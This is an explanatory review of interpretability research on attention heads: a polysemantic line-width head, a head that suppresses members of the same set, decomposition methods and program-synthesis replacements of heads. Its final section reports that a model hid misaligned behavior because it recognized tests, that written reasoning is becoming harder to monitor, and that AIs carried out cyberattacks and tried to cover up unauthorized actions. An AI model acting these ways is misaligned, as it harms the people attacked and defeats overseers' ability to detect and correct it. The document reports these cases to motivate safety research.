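A model can solve the same timing problem by writing out its work, because a written result is available to the lowest layers at every later position. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a model trained to reach a target number through written calculations. After the model wrote a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Most were in the first half of the layers, and disabling these heads could stop the model from verifying its result.

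## One attention head across many kinds of text

Researchers usually discover an attention head through one task and name it after that task, but the head runs on every text the model processes. Luger and colleagues used an interactive tool called HeadVis to follow several of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads across ordinary text, and found that the heads rarely behaved as a narrow task had suggested.

### The line-width head

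Anthropic researchers already knew that one of these heads, in an early layer, measures line width. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model needs to know how long the earlier lines were to predict the next line break. If those had about 60 characters and the current line has 55, an eight-letter word must go on the next line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied this ability in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025). At a line break, the head attends to the previous line break and computes the width of the line between them, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before.

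On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces of years and words that the tokenizer has split. Haiku's tokenizer cuts every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Line breaks, years and split words made up most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

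These could still be a single behavior, because tokens that look different to a reader may produce similar vectors inside the head. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They plotted each set using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three plots, line breaks, years and split words formed separate clusters. The researchers labeled the points using fixed rules about the tokens, such as "a three-digit number right after a 1", so the plotting method did not force the labels to match the clusters.

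However, separate clusters in such a plot don't always affect the head's attention scores. Suppose its key is (5, 1) at one kind of token and (−5, 1) at another, and its query is (0, 2). The keys form two distant clusters, but both give a raw score of 2. This is why Luger and colleagues treat the plots as a source of hypotheses. They have not done a more direct test, which would be to find parameters for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviors, and show that together they reproduce the original head's output.

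They also compared features using the head's own matrices. The features closest to a feature for years were all about years, whereas the same comparison for the answer-selection head had given features from a much broader range of texts. This supports the idea that handling years is a separate function of the line-width head. But the comparison uses only the model's parameters, and according to Turner and colleagues, many of the connections calculated from Haiku's parameters are between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

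Even for years, the description is incomplete. QK attribution suggested a rule in which a key feature for the token "1" matches query features for three-digit endings. This rule should apply to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each one in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff, and it wasn't apparent from the attention patterns or the attributions on individual examples. The rule fails for only 13 of the 1,000 years, but those 13 are recent enough to come up often in modern text.

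### How a head can do unrelated jobs

The line-width head is polysemantic, though perhaps not in the way neurons are. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its functions, an arrangement called superposition.

A head can write in many directions. For example, it could write (1, 0) when it joins the halves of a year and (0, 1) when it joins the pieces of a word, and a later component could distinguish the two cases from this head's output alone. A head can therefore be polysemantic with or without superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head involves superposition.

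### A head that attends to the odd one out

A head in one of Haiku's middle layers was harder to interpret. The tokens with the highest average attention were mostly places, along with some people and sports teams, so the head seemed to connect related names. In one passage, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for.

Luger and colleagues then wrote sentences in which one item didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, more than to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

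A systematic test used 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and stated that all five were in a certain country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that favored one of the five cities at random would favor the foreign one 20% of the time.

The pattern also appears in the head's query and key vectors. The researchers computed the head's query at each country's name and its key at each city's name, using short phrases such as "The country X". They then subtracted the averages over all countries and all cities to isolate what distinguishes each country or city from the others. The average cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, before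 the head's query and key matrices are applied, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the matrices turn a weak positive similarity into a strong negative one.

These figures suggest that the head lowers the scores of the country's own cities rather than detecting foreign cities as such. Softmax then gives more weight to what is left. If the four domestic cities score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention among the five cities, and each domestic city gets 9%. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. It affects where the head attends, unlike copy suppression in GPT-2 small, which lowers a word's score as the next token.

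The experiments on this head concern only its attention, so they don't show what it copies from the foreign city or what later layers do with the result. The pattern was also less clear in ordinary text than in the constructed sentences. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended between places that were all in the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places.

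### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

One passage, about a trip to Zambia, did not seem to fit at all. It mentions Ivory Coast once, and at "Ivory" the head gave 87% of its attention to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

According to QK attribution, the largest contribution to the attention score came from a feature for Ivory Coast in the query and a feature for Zambia in the key, although the key belonged to the word "a". The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a" again.

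| Name in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

Names that belong with Zambia attended to "a" much less than most others did, as same-set suppression predicts. But in the test sentences, the country attended to the item that did not fit, while here the country that does not fit attends to a word associated with the rest of the passage. The median of 0.27 is also far below 0.87, so being out of place explains only part of the attention from "Ivory".

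The researchers still had to explain how a Zambia feature became active at "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They searched for a head that attends from "a" to this word and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the later head's keys use. The two heads compose in the same way as the previous-token head and the induction head in "Aunt Sally".

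Each step of this account is plausible, but the replacements changed only the name that attends. Removing the Zambia feature from the key at "a" would test more directly whether that feature causes the head to attend to "a".

A heat map of this head would show a dark cell connecting "Ivory" and "a", and a reader would probably dismiss it as noise.

### What a full account of attention would need

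For MLP layers, researchers can train a transcoder, a second network that imitates a layer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. The imitation is imperfect, but the features are often easier to interpret than the layer's neurons. No equivalent exists for attention. Luger and colleagues want to break an attention layer into "attentional features", units that each do one thing and together reproduce the layer. They describe four obstacles.

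Researchers don't yet know what such units look like, so they study whole heads instead, and they have seen few kinds of behavior. They know especially little about heads that attend over long distances. They may also be missing rules that depend on competition between tokens. Suppose a head gives tokens of type A a score of 8, type B a score of 4, and ten other tokens a score of 0 each. When the text contains one A and one B, A gets 98% of the attention and B gets 2%. Without A, B gets 85%. The head follows the rule "attend to A if there is one, otherwise to B". Luger and colleagues have so far examined one pair of tokens at a time, which would not reveal this rule.

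Polysemantic heads are another obstacle, but the line-width head makes this obstacle look manageable. The head is in an early layer, where attention patterns are fairly easy to read, and its behaviors separate cleanly. Luger and colleagues found it without much searching, so they expect there are others like it. They propose using such heads to test methods that split heads apart.

The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which several heads share one behavior. The examples where each head attends most strongly might then suggest a different, plausible function for each, while the shared behavior appears only in the weak attention of many heads. Switching off any single head would barely affect the shared behavior. Luger and colleagues suspect this happens, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Simplified models produce forms of it, but it is unclear whether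 real heads behave the same way.

The remaining obstacle is that a head might be hard to describe even if it had exactly one job. A simple neuron reads from one direction and writes to one direction, but a head compares queries and keys along many pairs of directions at once, up to 64 in GPT-2 small. The number of pairs it needs is called its rank. Luger and colleagues suspect that rank-one heads can't be added together to approximate every real head. Most attentional features may need only two to six pairs, and researchers have some experience interpreting features of that rank. If some features need nearly all the available pairs, a correct decomposition could still leave units that nobody can describe. The answer-selection head may be one of these.

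### Splitting heads into simpler parts

Several methods already try to decompose attention layers, and they differ mainly in how they treat the attention patterns:

- Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs split up what the heads have already written.
- Multi-token transcoders learn new features for what to copy, but combine the original model's attention patterns without changing them.
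- Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, also learns new QK circuits, each of which serves a group of features.

In all of these methods, each feature writes in a single direction, which could help with both polysemanticity and superposition. If a head has several jobs, it writes the result of each job in a different direction, so different features can represent them. If several heads share one job, their combined output still points in one direction, so a single feature can represent it.

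But using one output direction per feature works poorly for some heads that do a single, general job. A successor head turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, so "Monday" promotes "Tuesday" and "March" promotes "April". Each result needs its own direction, so days and months alone would take 19 features, although "move one step forward" may describe the whole behavior better. Copying in induction heads has the same problem, because each copied token would need its own feature. The methods also leave the QK side as hard to interpret as before. Luger and colleagues suggest trying the methods on a few early heads that researchers already understand.

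### Categories in the space of queries and keys

Luger and colleagues needed a dictionary of ten million learned features to explain the attention from "Ivory". Lee and colleagues' method needs no dictionary, but researchers must decide in advance which property to look for. Lee and colleagues applied it to filter heads, which do roughly the opposite of same-set suppression. These heads attend to the members of a requested category in a list, such as the fruits in a list of fruits, animals and vehicles.

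For each category, the method compares queries with two groups of keys:

ΔC = average of q kᵀ over items in the category − average of q kᵀ over all other items

The product q kᵀ is a table in which each number in the query multiplies each number in the key. Suppose the query for "animals" is (2, 1), and the average key is (3, 1) for animals and (0, 1) for everything else. The two tables are [6, 2; 3, 1] and [0, 2; 0, 1]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels what the two groups have in common and leaves [6, 0; 3, 0]. Only the first number in the key contributes to this difference, so the head uses that number to distinguish animals from other items. In a real head, singular value decomposition finds the corresponding directions.

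Lee and colleagues tested fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and each category needed only one pair of directions. The method may explain much of this simplicity. If the query hardly varies within a category, ΔC will have only one important pair, however complicated the keys are.

An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers swapped parts of the keys between a requested item, such as a fruit, and an item from another category, such as an animal. Swapping the parts that lie in the five category directions moved much more attention from the requested item to the other than swapping the parts in five random directions. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so the head must also use information that the five category directions don't capture.

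A head can also use several criteria for a single job. In another experiment, prompts described nine objects in lettered boxes and then asked about one, such as "Which box is the jam in?" Some heads found the right box using both the object's identity and its place in the order of mention. Order took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Exchanging either part of the keys moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Two separate matches inside a head therefore don't show that it has two jobs.

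Lee and colleagues also trained artificial heads on known properties. When the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head encoded them in shared directions, and the method no longer recovered the right number of dimensions for each. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens in real models.

### Replacing heads with short programs

If people can state a head's job precisely, they should be able to write it as a program. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried this for every head in four models. For each head, they summarized its strongest attention weights on simple children's stories and gave the summary to a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4. The language model wrote a Python function to predict the head's attention pattern from the text alone, and could revise it once after seeing its best and worst predictions.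 The final library had 1,664 programs, one per head, and cost about $150 to produce.

They scored each program by how much its predicted weights overlap with the real ones:

overlap = sum of the smaller weight in each cell / sum of the larger weight in each cell

A head often matched another head's program better than its own, so the researchers gave each head the best-matching program in the library. The main text of the paper reports that these programs had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in a Llama model with three billion parameters. The appendix instead gives 61% for GPT-2 small and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, which reads in both directions, was the hardest to imitate.

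Attention sinks make a high overlap easier to achieve. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to three tokens, and a program always predicts 1, 0 and 0. The overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%, although the program describes only the sink. Programs that attend mainly to the first token were the best match for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads.

Replacing heads with their programs inside the model is a stronger test. Hayes and colleagues replaced each head's attention pattern with the one its program predicted and left the OV circuit unchanged, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% when 5–10% of the heads were replaced.

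Switching the same heads off is a better comparison than giving them the wrong programs, because a head that copies from the wrong places can do more harm than no head at all. In GPT-2 small and Llama, the right programs preserved perplexity better than switching the heads off at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or switched off, probably because the first heads to be replaced were mostly sinks.

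The same caution applies to the paper's most striking result, that programs can replace 30–40% of all heads without a significant loss on six sets of multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed heads instead, up to about half of them in GPT-2 small and a third in TinyLlama, the models scored almost as well. Each test also used only 200 questions, which leaves a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. For many of these heads, the benchmarks don't show whether the program is correct or the head is unnecessary.

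A substantial fraction of heads had an overlap below 60%, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully described the heads of any model. Programs based on children's stories may also leave out functions that heads rarely perform on such stories. The stories contain few dates and probably few lines of fixed width, so the program for a head like Haiku's line-width head might describe only how it joins split words.

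### Two labs change their priorities

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. One of them, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, announced its change on December 1, 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The team measures progress on "proxy tasks", which have objective results and stand in for the real goal.

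The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It spent much of 2024 on them and got them to reconstruct a model's vectors more accurately for a given number of active features. But the researchers could not say what a smaller error meant in practice, or how small it would have to be. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, they expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar text, but this was mostly false. Nanda and colleagues conclude that interpretability's practical successes so far have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They don't rule out that it could work with more time, and they don't call for others to stop pursuing it.

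Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda emphasizes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. The researchers didn't need to know which heads carried the information that the model was being tested.

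Some researchers disagreed with the change. One reader replied to the announcement that major discoveries seldom begin with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of theirs. Cammarata has since argued that the outlook for reverse-engineering is much better than the field had feared, but that argument is based on neurons, not attention heads.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

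One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

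Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AIs have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, or which parts of the context influenced its decision.
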